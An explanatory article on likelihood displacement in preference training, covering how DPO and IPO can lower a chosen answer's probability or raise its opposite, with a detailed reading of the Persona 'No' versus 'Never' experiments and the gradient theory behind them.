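# How preference training can raise the probability of answers with the opposite meaning

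## What does preference training ask of a model, and what does it leave open?

Training a language model to prefer the answer "No" over "Never" can sharply raise the probability that it answers "Yes". In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) saw this in small open models they had trained on a single prompt with one-word answers.

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. A developer collects prompts with two responses each, a person or another model marks the better response, and training shifts the model towards responses like the marked ones. Developers use it to make models follow instructions, write better summaries and turn down dangerous requests. It works often enough to have become routine, so the "Yes" result is odd. Nothing in the data favoured "Yes", and the training succeeded by its own measure. The explanation depends on how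 a model assigns probabilities to answers and what the training formula measures.

### Probabilities over answers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. ("No", "no" and "No" with a space in front are three different tokens.) From the text so far, here a prompt $x$, a neural network computes a vector, the hidden embedding $h_x$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary also has a vector of its own, the unembedding $W_z$, which is the same whatever the text. The inner product of the two vectors is the token's score, and the softmax function converts scores into probabilities:

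$$\pi(z \mid x) = \frac{\exp\langle W_z, h_x\rangle}{\sum_{z'} \exp\langle W_{z'}, h_x\rangle}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose "No", "Never" and "Yes" were the only tokens, with scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, so their probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Because all tokens share a denominator, raising the score of "Yes" makes "No" less likely even if the score of "No" doesn't change.

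For a longer response $y$, the model computes the probability of the first token given the prompt, then of the second given the prompt and the first token, and so on. The probability of $y$ is the product of these probabilities. Such products are tiny, so researchers work with the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum over tokens. On this log-probability scale, a fall of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7, and a fall of 10 divides it by about 22,000.

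### From comparisons to a loss

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The responses may come from the model being trained (on-policy data) or from an existing dataset.

Preference training usually follows a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce responses supplied by the developer. These are often the chosen responses from the preference pairs used later. The SFT loss, the number that training minimizes, is $-\ln \pi(y \mid x)$ for each supplied response $y$. It falls only if that response becomes more likely. Comparisons are attractive because people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than experts can write good ones, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out. But a comparison supplies only relative information.

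In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to use comparisons, developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical reward $r(x,y)$. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. They then train the language model to maximize its reward minus a penalty for diverging from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage.

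Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can skip the separate reward model. The best solution of the second step has a known form,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), for one pair:

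$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. The natural interpretation, also found in the original paper, is that each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected response less likely.

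Regrouping the terms shows how little the formula fixes. Define the margin as $M(\pi) = \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \ln \pi(y^- \mid x)$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[M(\pi) - M(\pi_{\text{ref}})]\big).$$

The reference margin is fixed during training, so the loss on a pair depends only on the trained model's margin, not on either answer's probability separately. At the start, the two margins are equal and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. As the trained model's margin widens, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it.

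That last property bothered Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If raters always prefer one response to the other, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal model then gives the rejected response zero probability however strong the penalty. A dataset with one label per pair looks unanimous on every pair. Their alternative, IPO, aims at a fixed margin:

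$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(M(\pi) - M(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $\tau > 0$ sets the target, which is $1/(2\tau)$ above the reference margin. IPO therefore limits how far the margin should rise. Its loss still depends only on the margin, as do several other losses that Razin and colleagues analyze together with DPO.

### Two endings with the same loss

Take the three-token model from above, with "No" as the chosen response and "Never" as the rejected one. Here are two ways in which training might end:

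| | No | Never | Yes | No ÷ Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Ending A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Ending B | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 8 |

Ending A is what a developer would want. In ending B the model answers "Yes" nine times out of ten. Yet in both endings "No" is eight times as likely as "Never", so the margin has risen from $\ln 2$ to $\ln 8$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626 in both cases. Another value of $\beta$ would change these losses, but they would still be equal. The IPO losses are also equal. With a target of $\ln 4$ above the reference margin, both are exactly zero.

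Let $s$ be the combined probability of "No" and "Never". Any model with $\frac{8}{9}s$ on "No", $\frac{1}{9}s$ on "Never" and $1-s$ on "Yes" has the same loss, whether $s$ is 0.9 (ending A), 0.09 (ending B) or one in a million. The loss constrains the ratio of "No" to "Never" but not $s$. Since probabilities sum to one, any probability the pair loses goes to other responses. A real model has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens and vastly more possible responses, and no term in the loss specifies which of them gain that probability.

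In RLHF, the reference model is meant to prevent this through a penalty for drift, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two models over all responses. This divergence is 0.12 for ending A and 1.81 for ending B, so the penalty distinguishes them. DPO inherits $\beta$ and the reference model from that objective, but its loss evaluates them only on the responses in the data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss also follows from a second problem, in which the drift penalty covers only responses that occur in the preference data. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, every optimal solution of that problem gives the responses in the data, including the chosen ones, at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of their reference probability. This result describes what the loss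 permits, but where a particular training run ends up also depends on the path it takes from its starting point.

The logarithm in the DPO loss adds to the incentive to lower the rejected response's probability rather than raise the chosen one's. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) maps the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The loss is lowest where the rejected probability is near zero, whatever the chosen probability. This is because raising the chosen response from 0.4 to 1 would add only 0.92 to the margin, while cutting the rejected response from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.3, and further cuts add more without limit.

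In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models on summaries of Reddit posts. In some runs, the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grew while both log-probabilities rose, and in others it grew while both fell. Cho and colleagues used DPO to train a model with half a billion parameters on a small part of a standard preference dataset, and both the chosen and rejected responses lost probability as training went on.

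The margin can grow even as the chosen responses become much less probable. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) applied DPO to Pythia-410M, a small open model, using pairs of helpful and harmless dialogue. The margin grew by 14.45, an excellent result as measured by the loss. But the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90, making them roughly 150,000 times less probable, while that of the rejected responses fell by 26.35. The log-probability of the model's own most likely outputs rose by 5.85. With IPO in the same set-up, the margin grew by 8.48 and the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by only 0.95, so the fixed target greatly reduced the fall in probability but did not eliminate it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the fall on held-out test data as well as on training pairs. These measurements come mostly from small models, but the algebra of the margin is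 the same at any size.

### Displacement and flips

Razin and colleagues gave the effect its usual name, likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The same definition applies to a single pair. Ending B, unlike ending A, is a case of displacement, because the probability of "No" fell from 0.60 to 0.08.

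Whether displacement does harm depends on which responses gain probability. In benign displacement, they are as good as the chosen response. If the third token in the example had been "no" in lower case, ending B would have been benign, and a user would hardly notice the change. Displacement is catastrophic when the responses that gain are much worse than the chosen one. A flip is catastrophic displacement in which they mean the opposite, as "Yes" does here. Catastrophic displacement can also occur without a flip, as when a correct solution to a mathematics problem loses probability to wrong solutions that are not its opposite. Razin and colleagues note that on such problems, where few responses are correct, almost any displacement is catastrophic.

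A flip is also different from a failure to learn the comparison. In ending B, the model ranks "No" above "Never" more firmly than before, so it would pass a test of whether it ranks the chosen response first. The problem is the increased probability of an answer with the opposite meaning, which is outside the pair.

Several groups noticed falling chosen probabilities in 2024, before the effect had this name. Pal and colleagues described it early that year, in work on pairs whose two responses differ by only a few words. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) reports it for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where the fall under plain DPO was larger if the model had first gone through SFT on the chosen answers. By April, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, called the fall well observed and argued that one should expect it after SFT on the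 chosen answers. The usual response was to add to the loss an SFT term for the chosen answer. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) still adds such a term and reports that it beats plain DPO on social sycophancy.

The terminology is not quite settled. Pipano and colleagues use "probability displacement" for cases where the probabilities of both responses in a pair fall towards zero. Most early work tracked the falling probability of the chosen response. Razin and colleagues also recorded which tokens became more likely, using prompts simple enough that anyone could see whether the new most likely token meant the same as the old one.

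## What happened when models were trained to prefer "No" over "Never"?

By 2024, researchers had proposed several explanations for why chosen responses lose probability. Some blamed limited model capacity, while others blamed interference between many training examples or the tokens shared by two long responses. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues pointed to the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by removing the conditions they depend on. They trained on a single prompt, with one preference pair whose answers were one token each, and then repeated the experiment without SFT.

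### One prompt, two tokens

Razin and colleagues used the 1,000 prompts for a trait called "ends justify means" from Persona, a dataset that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. Each prompt asks a model whether it would say a given statement. In a talk, Razin gave the example "Doing bad things is sometimes necessary in order to accomplish important goals". A model that answers "Yes" endorses the statement, so a developer who wants a safe model would train it towards "No".

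The experiment began with one epoch of SFT, a single pass through all 1,000 prompts in about 32 updates of 32 prompts each. For statements that express the trait, the researchers drew the answer at random from "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". For the rest, they drew it from "Yes", "Yeah", "Sure", "Certainly" and "Absolutely".

The researchers then used DPO to train on a single randomly chosen prompt for 100 steps, with the same preference pair at every step and $\beta = 0.1$. They did this ten times for each pair, varying the prompt, on three open models: OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They discarded every run in which the loss rose at any step, to rule out unstable optimization as the cause of a falling probability. At least five runs remained for each model and pair. Higher and lower learning rates gave similar results.

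The main results cover two pairs per model, which Razin and colleagues describe as representative. In the table, an underscore stands for a space at the start of a token.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Gainers similar in meaning | Other notable gainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | _Yes, _yes | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | _No | Yes, _Yes, _yes |
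| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | _Yes, _yes | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, _No | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, _yes, _Yes | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, _Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The probability of the chosen token fell in all six cases, so a fall requires neither a large dataset nor long responses. But the size of the fall is a poor guide to the harm. The largest fall, in Llama, was benign because the probability moved from "Yes" to other spellings of "Yes". In all three models, only such spelling variants appeared when the rejected token was the opposite answer. Answers with the opposite meaning appeared when the chosen and rejected tokens were near-synonyms. Training on "No" over "Never" does not directly push "Yes" down, as training on "No" over "Yes" would, and the model's token vectors can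 even favour "Yes".

For the last column, Razin and colleagues counted a gain as catastrophic if the token's meaning was distinct from that of the chosen one, which is a looser test than opposite meaning. "Maybe" is a hedge and hardly the opposite of "Sure", though counting it has some logic because the SFT labels grouped it with "No". Still, the Llama result shows a reversal of meaning only to the extent that "No" and "Never" gained probability.

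### Falls from a peak

Razin and colleagues use "0.85 → 0.01" to report the largest drop in the probability of "No" between any two steps of a run, consecutive or not, averaged over runs. These figures are not the probabilities before and after training. The first can be a peak that training itself produced, and the second can be a low from which the probability later recovers.

Their appendix makes it possible to check. It lists, for steps 5, 25 and 100, the tokens that were among the three largest gainers in any run, with the average gain since the start of DPO. These are the entries for the chosen token itself, with the number of runs in which it made the top three:

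| Model and pair | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, No over Never | +0.27 (4 of 8) | not in top three | +0.02 (1 of 8) |
| Gemma-2B, No over Never | +0.82 (10 of 10) | +0.86 (10 of 10) | +0.84 (10 of 10) |
| Llama-3-8B, Sure over Yes | +0.79 (4 of 5) | +0.85 (5 of 5) | +0.86 (5 of 5) |
| OLMo-1B, Yes over No | +0.87 (8 of 8) | +0.42 (8 of 8) | +0.18 (8 of 8) |
| Gemma-2B, Yes over No | +0.88 (10 of 10) | +0.93 (10 of 10) | +0.71 (10 of 10) |
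| Llama-3-8B, Yes over No | +0.53 (10 of 10) | +0.24 (7 of 10) | not in top three |

In Gemma, the probability of "No" was 0.86 higher at step 25 than at the start of training. Probabilities cannot exceed one, so it must have started at 0.14 or less on average. DPO had therefore already raised it to the 0.65 in the headline figure before it dropped to 0.44, and it later rose higher still. The probability of "Sure" in Llama also started at 0.14 or less. At some point it reached 0.98, fell to 0.39, and then recovered to end the run at 0.86 or more.

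If step 100 counts as the end of training, four of the six cases are not displacement, because the chosen token's probability ended well above where it started.

The other two cases were benign because the probability moved mostly to other spellings of the preferred answer. In Llama, trained on "Yes" over "No", three other spellings of "yes" had together gained 0.97 in probability by step 100, which leaves at most 0.03 for "Yes" itself. In OLMo, trained on "No" over "Never", "_no" and "_No" had together gained 0.84, while "No" had gained very little.

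Razin and colleagues kept only runs whose loss decreased at every step, so the margin between the chosen and rejected tokens widened throughout, even as the chosen token's probability collapsed. These runs show that DPO can sharply lower a chosen answer's probability in about the simplest possible setting, but they don't show that a model went from answering "No" 85% of the time before training to 1% of the time after.

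### When "Yes" rose, and for how long

OLMo provides the best evidence for a flip. At step 5, "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained the most in all eight surviving runs, with an average gain of 0.40. "_Yes" was in the top three in five of the runs (+0.18) and "_yes" in four (+0.30). If training had stopped there, the model would have been much more likely to endorse the statement than before.

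By step 25, no spelling of "yes" was among the top three in any run. "_no" had gained 0.90 and "_No" 0.09, so the two tokens had nearly all the probability. At step 100 they still had most of the probability but shared it about equally.

In four of the eight runs, "No" was among the top gainers at step 5, up by 0.27 on average compared with the start. The gain for "Yes" in those runs must therefore have come from "Never" and other tokens, perhaps the other answers used in SFT, and not from "No", as the usual description has it.

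*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar pattern. In its experiment, DPO raised the probability of both the chosen response and a third answer, neither chosen nor rejected, that was already likely after SFT. An undesirable answer can therefore become more likely even when the chosen one does too, so checking only the chosen answer would miss this.

In OLMo, the fall of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and the rise of "Yes" may be partly separate events, although the summary table places them side by side. In the four runs where "No" was still high at step 5, its probability had almost vanished by step 25, when nearly all the probability was on two other spellings, "_no" and "_No". At least part of the fall therefore came after the snapshot in which "Yes" was high. The published snapshots are too far apart to show whether some of the probability also moved to "Yes" in between.

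The flip is much weaker in Gemma. After SFT and five steps of DPO on "No" over "Never", "Yeah" was among the tokens that gained the most probability in one run of ten, rising by 0.13, and "yes" was among them in two, rising by about 0.004. "No" gained 0.82 on average across all ten runs. In Llama, trained on "Sure" over "Yes", the tokens "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" each made the top three in one run out of five at step 5, with gains of 0.11, 0.15, 0.23 and 0.34. Some of these gains are large, but only five of the original ten runs had passed the filter, and by step 25 none of the four tokens was still in the top three.

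### Without SFT, and with IPO

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment on base models, without the SFT stage, and then with SFT but using IPO in place of DPO. For "No" over "Never", the affirmative answer that gained most at each point was as follows:

| Model and training | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, SFT then DPO | Yes +0.40 (8 of 8) | none | none |
| OLMo-1B, DPO only | none | none | none |
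| OLMo-1B, SFT then IPO | Yes +0.05 (9 of 10) | Yes +0.50 (10 of 10) | _yes, under 0.0000001 (1 of 10) |
| Gemma-2B, SFT then DPO | Yeah +0.13 (1 of 10) | none | none |
| Gemma-2B, DPO only | Yes +0.40 (7 of 10) | none | none |
| Gemma-2B, SFT then IPO | Yeah +0.03 (8 of 10) | Yeah +0.45 (6 of 10) | none |

"None" means that no affirmative token was among the top three gainers in any run. One could have ranked lower.

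SFT had opposite effects in the two models. In OLMo, the flip appeared only after SFT. Without SFT, "No" had gained 0.98 in probability by step 5 in all ten runs, and what it later lost went to "_No". In Gemma, the flip was rare after SFT and common without it, so a flip doesn't require SFT on the chosen answers. *Stable Preference Optimization* attributes the third answer's rise to its high probability after SFT. That may be true for OLMo, but it can't explain the flips in Gemma without SFT. Two small models are too few to say which pattern is typical.

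When Razin and colleagues trained the base Gemma model to prefer "Yes" over "No", "Something" was among the words that gained the most probability at step 5 in four of nine runs, up by 0.33. Lowercase "something" was among them in three runs, up by 0.23. They class this as catastrophic, which is reasonable because "Something" doesn't answer the question, but it isn't a shift to the opposite meaning.

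Llama is the clearest example of how far a probability can swing while the loss falls smoothly. When it was trained without SFT to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" had risen by 0.88 at step 5. At step 25, the token that had gained the most probability in all five surviving runs was "_certain", up by 0.93. By step 100, "Sure" had recovered to 0.99 above its starting value. The summary figure for this case is a fall from 0.99 to 0.00, the largest in the set, even though the model almost always gave the preferred answer by the end of training.

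Some probabilities fell much less with IPO than with DPO, as one might hope from a loss that aims at a fixed margin. In Gemma, the largest average drop for "No" was from 0.62 to 0.59, and in Llama, "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.95 rather than to 0.03. In OLMo, however, "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01, about as far as with DPO, and the flip was if anything stronger, with "Yes" up by 0.50 at step 25 in every run.

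The effect came later with IPO than with DPO, which is consistent with their different learning rates. Razin and colleagues had to use a rate ten times lower for IPO to keep training stable, so each step moved the model less. Because the settings differed, this is not a clean comparison of the two losses.

When Gemma was trained with IPO, the chosen answer and its opposite again rose together. At step 25, "No" was up by 0.53 in nine runs, and "Yeah" was up by 0.45 in six. Checking for a fall in the chosen token would not have revealed this flip, because the token hardly fell.

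By step 100 of OLMo's IPO runs, "_no" and "_No" had taken practically all the probability. In eight of the ten runs, the token ranked third by probability gain was an irrelevant one, such as "_homepage" or "_coronal", that had in fact lost a minute amount. Every lower-ranked token, including "No", must have lost at least as much. This is true displacement from start to finish, but it is benign because the probability moved to tokens with the same meaning as "No".

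The appendix covers eighteen combinations of model, pair and training method. At step 100, "_yes" in OLMo is the only token in any top three that means the opposite of the chosen one, and its gain is about 0.00000005. Every sizeable flip in these experiments had ended by then.

### Does a passing flip matter?

People don't normally train a model 100 times in a row on the same pair, so we can't conclude that longer training solves the problem. In an ordinary run, each pair comes up once per epoch, and Razin and colleagues used a single epoch in their experiments with larger datasets. Step 5 is therefore closer to practice than step 100 in the number of times the model is trained on a pair.

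The comparison is loose, though, because ordinary training mixes in updates from other pairs. Five consecutive steps on one prompt can have a large effect, and in Gemma they raised "Yes" by 0.88. Neither snapshot directly predicts what would happen to one pair among thousands.

The falls seem to last longer on larger datasets. Pipano and colleagues cite eleven earlier works on both probabilities falling towards zero. The kind of recovery seen in Gemma and Llama may happen only when a model is trained on one pair, because no other example pushes the model in a different direction.

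*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) supports the idea that other examples matter. It used 64 prompts to compare a single update on one pair with the accumulated updates from many pairs. The single update raised the probability of the chosen response and others similar in meaning, lowered that of the rejected one, and barely changed that of unrelated responses. With many pairs, updates meant for one prompt also affected related responses to other prompts, which the paper suggests is a possible reason for displacement.

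The apparent contradiction with the Persona result may come from comparing one update with 100. Most of Razin and colleagues' chosen tokens were also above their starting values after five steps, yet they fell steeply at some point in the run. Taken together, the two experiments most plausibly suggest that a fall doesn't require many pairs but a lasting fall may often depend on them, though neither experiment tests this directly.

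In this experiment, Razin and colleagues measured the effect only on the prompt they trained the model on, so it is unknown whether OLMo at step 5 would also have said "Yes" to other statements about ends and means. All the Persona statements concern one trait. One-token answers make it easy to see which tokens gained probability, but they are unlike most of what language models write.

### Tests on newer models

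Later papers have cited these experiments more often than repeated them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still illustrates the harm of displacement with Razin and colleagues' result for Gemma-2B-IT, an instruction-tuned version of one of the small models they tested in 2024.

The closest follow-up on newer models is *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It again used Persona, this time with 80 training prompts about agreeableness. The chosen responses were short sentences ending in "yes" or "sure", and the rejected ones ended in "no" or "never". The models were Pythia-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Some were newer than the models in the first study, but none was larger than that study's mid-sized model.

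The study compares two ways to score a response. An explicit reward model computes the score from the hidden embedding of the whole response. An implicit reward model uses the log-ratio from the DPO loss, so training it amounts to DPO. The implicit model ranks a pair correctly if the margin in log-probability between the preferred and dispreferred responses has grown since the start of training.

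After 50 epochs, both the explicit and implicit reward models ranked the trained wordings perfectly. The researchers then replaced the endings with "certainly" or "absolutely" for agreement and "not really" or "nope" for disagreement, and also changed the sentence openings. The explicit models still made no mistakes, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, on both training prompts and new ones.

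If the models had learned nothing about the new wordings, we would expect an accuracy of about 50%. An accuracy of 2% means that training towards agreement made the paraphrased agreement less likely relative to the paraphrased disagreement in almost every case. The effect was still present after 50 epochs.

Not all of this result can be attributed to meaning, however. Both paraphrases of agreement begin "My response would be", and half of the rejected sentences in training began "My judgement". Training that made "My" less likely as a first word would by itself make the paraphrased agreement less likely, whatever came after it. The researchers concluded that implicit reward models depend heavily on particular tokens, which fits this explanation better than one in which "yes" turns into "no". Accuracy is also a relative measure. The agreeing and disagreeing paraphrases could both have become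 less likely, with the agreeing one falling further, in which case the model would be no more likely to say "nope" than before.

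## Why can training towards an answer make that answer less likely?

In the Persona runs, training on a single pair of one-token answers made the chosen answer lose most of its probability. Whatever causes this drop must therefore occur even when DPO updates a model on only one pair.

### One update

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, a billion or more of them in the Persona models. The gradient of a quantity is a vector with one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the quantity changes as that parameter increases. Let $g_+$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and $g_-$ that of the rejected response's. To make the chosen response more likely, and do nothing else, one would move the parameters a short way along $g_+$. A DPO update moves them along the difference between the two gradients:

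$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, c\,(g_+ - g_-), \qquad c = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,[M(\pi) - M(\pi_{\text{ref}})]\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The factor $c$ comes from differentiating the DPO loss. It starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the margin grows, but it is always positive, so it scales the update without changing its direction.

A small change in the parameters changes a log-probability by roughly the inner product of that change with the gradient. For the two responses, this gives

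$$\Delta \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta c\,\big(\|g_+\|^2 - \langle g_+, g_-\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \ln \pi(y^- \mid x) \approx \eta c\,\big(\langle g_+, g_-\rangle - \|g_-\|^2\big)$$

Training towards the chosen response raises its log-probability in proportion to $\|g_+\|^2$, while training against the rejected response lowers the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, most parameter changes that make the rejected response less likely also make the chosen one less likely. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement, because the change in each log-probability depends on the gradient of the other.

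Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, $\eta c\,\|g_+ - g_-\|^2$. A squared length can't be negative, so a small enough update never shrinks the margin, whatever happens to the two responses separately. Yuan and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

| Inner product of the gradients | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared lengths | rises | falls |
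| Between the two, with $g_-$ the longer gradient | falls | falls more |
| Between the two, with $g_+$ the longer gradient | rises more | rises |

The inner product is at most the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so it can't be larger than both squared lengths. A small update therefore never lowers the probability of the chosen response while raising that of the rejected one.

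In a toy example with two parameters, the gradients $g_+ = (1, 0)$ and $g_- = (2, 1)$ have an inner product of 2 and squared lengths of 1 and 5. In units of $\eta c$, the chosen log-probability changes by $1 - 2 = -1$ and the rejected one by $2 - 5 = -3$. The margin grows by 2, so the loss falls even though the chosen answer becomes less likely.

The probability of the chosen response can fall only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. Yuan and colleagues often found this to be the case, and the softmax function partly explains it. When the scores change, the log-probability of a very likely token hardly moves, while that of an unlikely token moves a lot. SFT on the chosen responses should therefore shorten their gradients, and DPO should lengthen those of the rejected responses as it makes them less likely. If so, the chosen response's probability could rise early in a run and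 fall later.

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a turn during the training of Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters. The quantity $\|g_+\|^2 - \langle g_+, g_-\rangle$ was positive at first and then became negative. The log-probability of the chosen answer rose slowly and then declined, while that of the rejected answer fell throughout. In the Persona runs, the probability of the chosen token also rose to a peak before it dropped.

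Any loss that depends only on the margin leads to the same condition, and only $c$ differs. This includes IPO as long as the margin is below its target. Some losses give the two log-probabilities different weights, $d_+$ and $d_-$, and then the chosen response rises as long as $\langle g_+, g_-\rangle$ is below $(d_+/d_-)\|g_+\|^2$. An added SFT term increases $d_+$, which makes the condition easier to meet. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries, both log-probabilities fell with DPO, and the chosen one rose with all four losses that had an extra term for it. The condition predicts this pattern, but almost any theory would predict that a term rewarding the chosen response helps.

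### One-token answers

The condition on the gradients doesn't explain why two responses should have similar gradients. Razin and colleagues answered this for one-token answers with a simplified model, in which the hidden embedding $h_x$ and the unembeddings $W_z$ are the only parameters and can change independently. This ignores the network that computes $h_x$. They also let the learning rate shrink towards zero, which turns the approximations above into exact rates of change.

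Let $p_+$, $p_-$ and $p_z$ be the current probabilities of the chosen token, the rejected token and any other token $z$, and let $W_+$ and $W_-$ be the unembeddings of the pair. Their result, Theorem 4 in the paper, is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln p_+ = c\,\Big[\,m - (1 - p_+ + p_-)\langle W_+, W_-\rangle - \sum_{z} p_z \langle W_z, W_+ - W_-\rangle\Big]$$

$$m = (1-p_+)\|W_+\|^2 + p_-\|W_-\|^2 + (1 - p_+ + p_-)\|h_x\|^2$$

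where the sum runs over all tokens outside the pair.

The term $m$ can't be negative, so it always raises the chosen token's probability. The term with $\langle W_+, W_-\rangle$ lowers it if the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens point in similar directions, which makes precise the intuition that training on similar answers can backfire. The sum lowers it if the unembeddings of the other tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, tend to point in the direction $W_+ - W_-$.

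DPO moves the hidden embedding along that direction, which changes the score of every token in the vocabulary, not only those in the pair. The chosen token gains probability only if its score rises by more than the average across all tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose "No" has a probability of 0.2, "Never" has 0.1 and all other tokens together have 0.7. Moving the hidden embedding raises the score of "No" by 0.01, lowers the score of "Never" by 0.03 and raises the score of every other token by 0.02. The average rise, weighted by probability, is 0.013. The log-probability of "No" therefore falls by about 0.003, even though its score rose. The log-probability of "Never" falls by about 0.043, so the margin between them grows.

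The term $\langle W_+, W_-\rangle$ is easy to overinterpret. Adding the same vector to every unembedding changes no probability at all, but it does change this inner product, and the other terms shift to compensate. It is therefore better to collect the terms. With $\bar W$ for the average unembedding, again weighted by probability, the bracket becomes

$$(1 - p_+ + p_-)\|h_x\|^2 + \langle W_+ - \bar W,\; W_+ - W_-\rangle$$

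The left-hand part is the effect of moving the unembeddings and is never negative. The right-hand part is the effect of moving the hidden embedding, and it is negative if the chosen and rejected tokens are sufficiently alike compared with the average token. If it is negative enough to outweigh the left-hand part, the chosen token becomes less likely.

The collected form also suggests why the chosen token so often rose before it fell. The right-hand part is a sum of contributions from each token, and the rejected token's contribution, $p_-\|W_+ - W_-\|^2$, favours the chosen token. This contribution vanishes once the rejected token has lost its probability, but DPO keeps updating the model. With $\beta = 0.1$, after the margin has grown by 10, which makes the ratio of chosen to rejected 22,000 times larger, $c$ is still 54% of its starting value. By then the hidden embedding is moving mainly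 to reinforce a comparison that the model has already learned. If a third token's score rises faster than the chosen token's, the third token can overtake it even from a negligible probability. Theorem 4 describes only the rate of change at one moment, so applying it to a whole run is an extrapolation, but it fits the Persona runs well.

### Freezing the hidden embedding

Suppose training can change the unembeddings but not the hidden embedding. A DPO update on one pair of one-token answers then adds a small multiple of $h_x$ to $W_+$, subtracts the same multiple from $W_-$ and leaves every other unembedding unchanged. The chosen token's score rises, the rejected token's score falls and no other score changes, so the chosen token's probability must rise.

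Razin and colleagues prove this as their Proposition 3. The rate of change is $c\,(1 - p_+ + p_-)\|h_x\|^2$, the left-hand part of the expression above, which can't be negative. So in this simplest setting, the chosen token can become less likely only if the hidden embedding moves. They use this result to argue against a rival explanation, the "squeezing effect", which other researchers had derived from a model with a frozen hidden embedding.

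Yuan and colleagues reached a compatible result for a model that spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens, including the chosen and rejected ones. With the hidden embedding frozen, the gradients of these two tokens' log-probabilities each have squared length $\frac{M-1}{M}\|h_x\|^2$, and their inner product is $-\frac{1}{M}\|h_x\|^2$. Because the inner product is negative, training raises the chosen token's probability and lowers the rejected token's.

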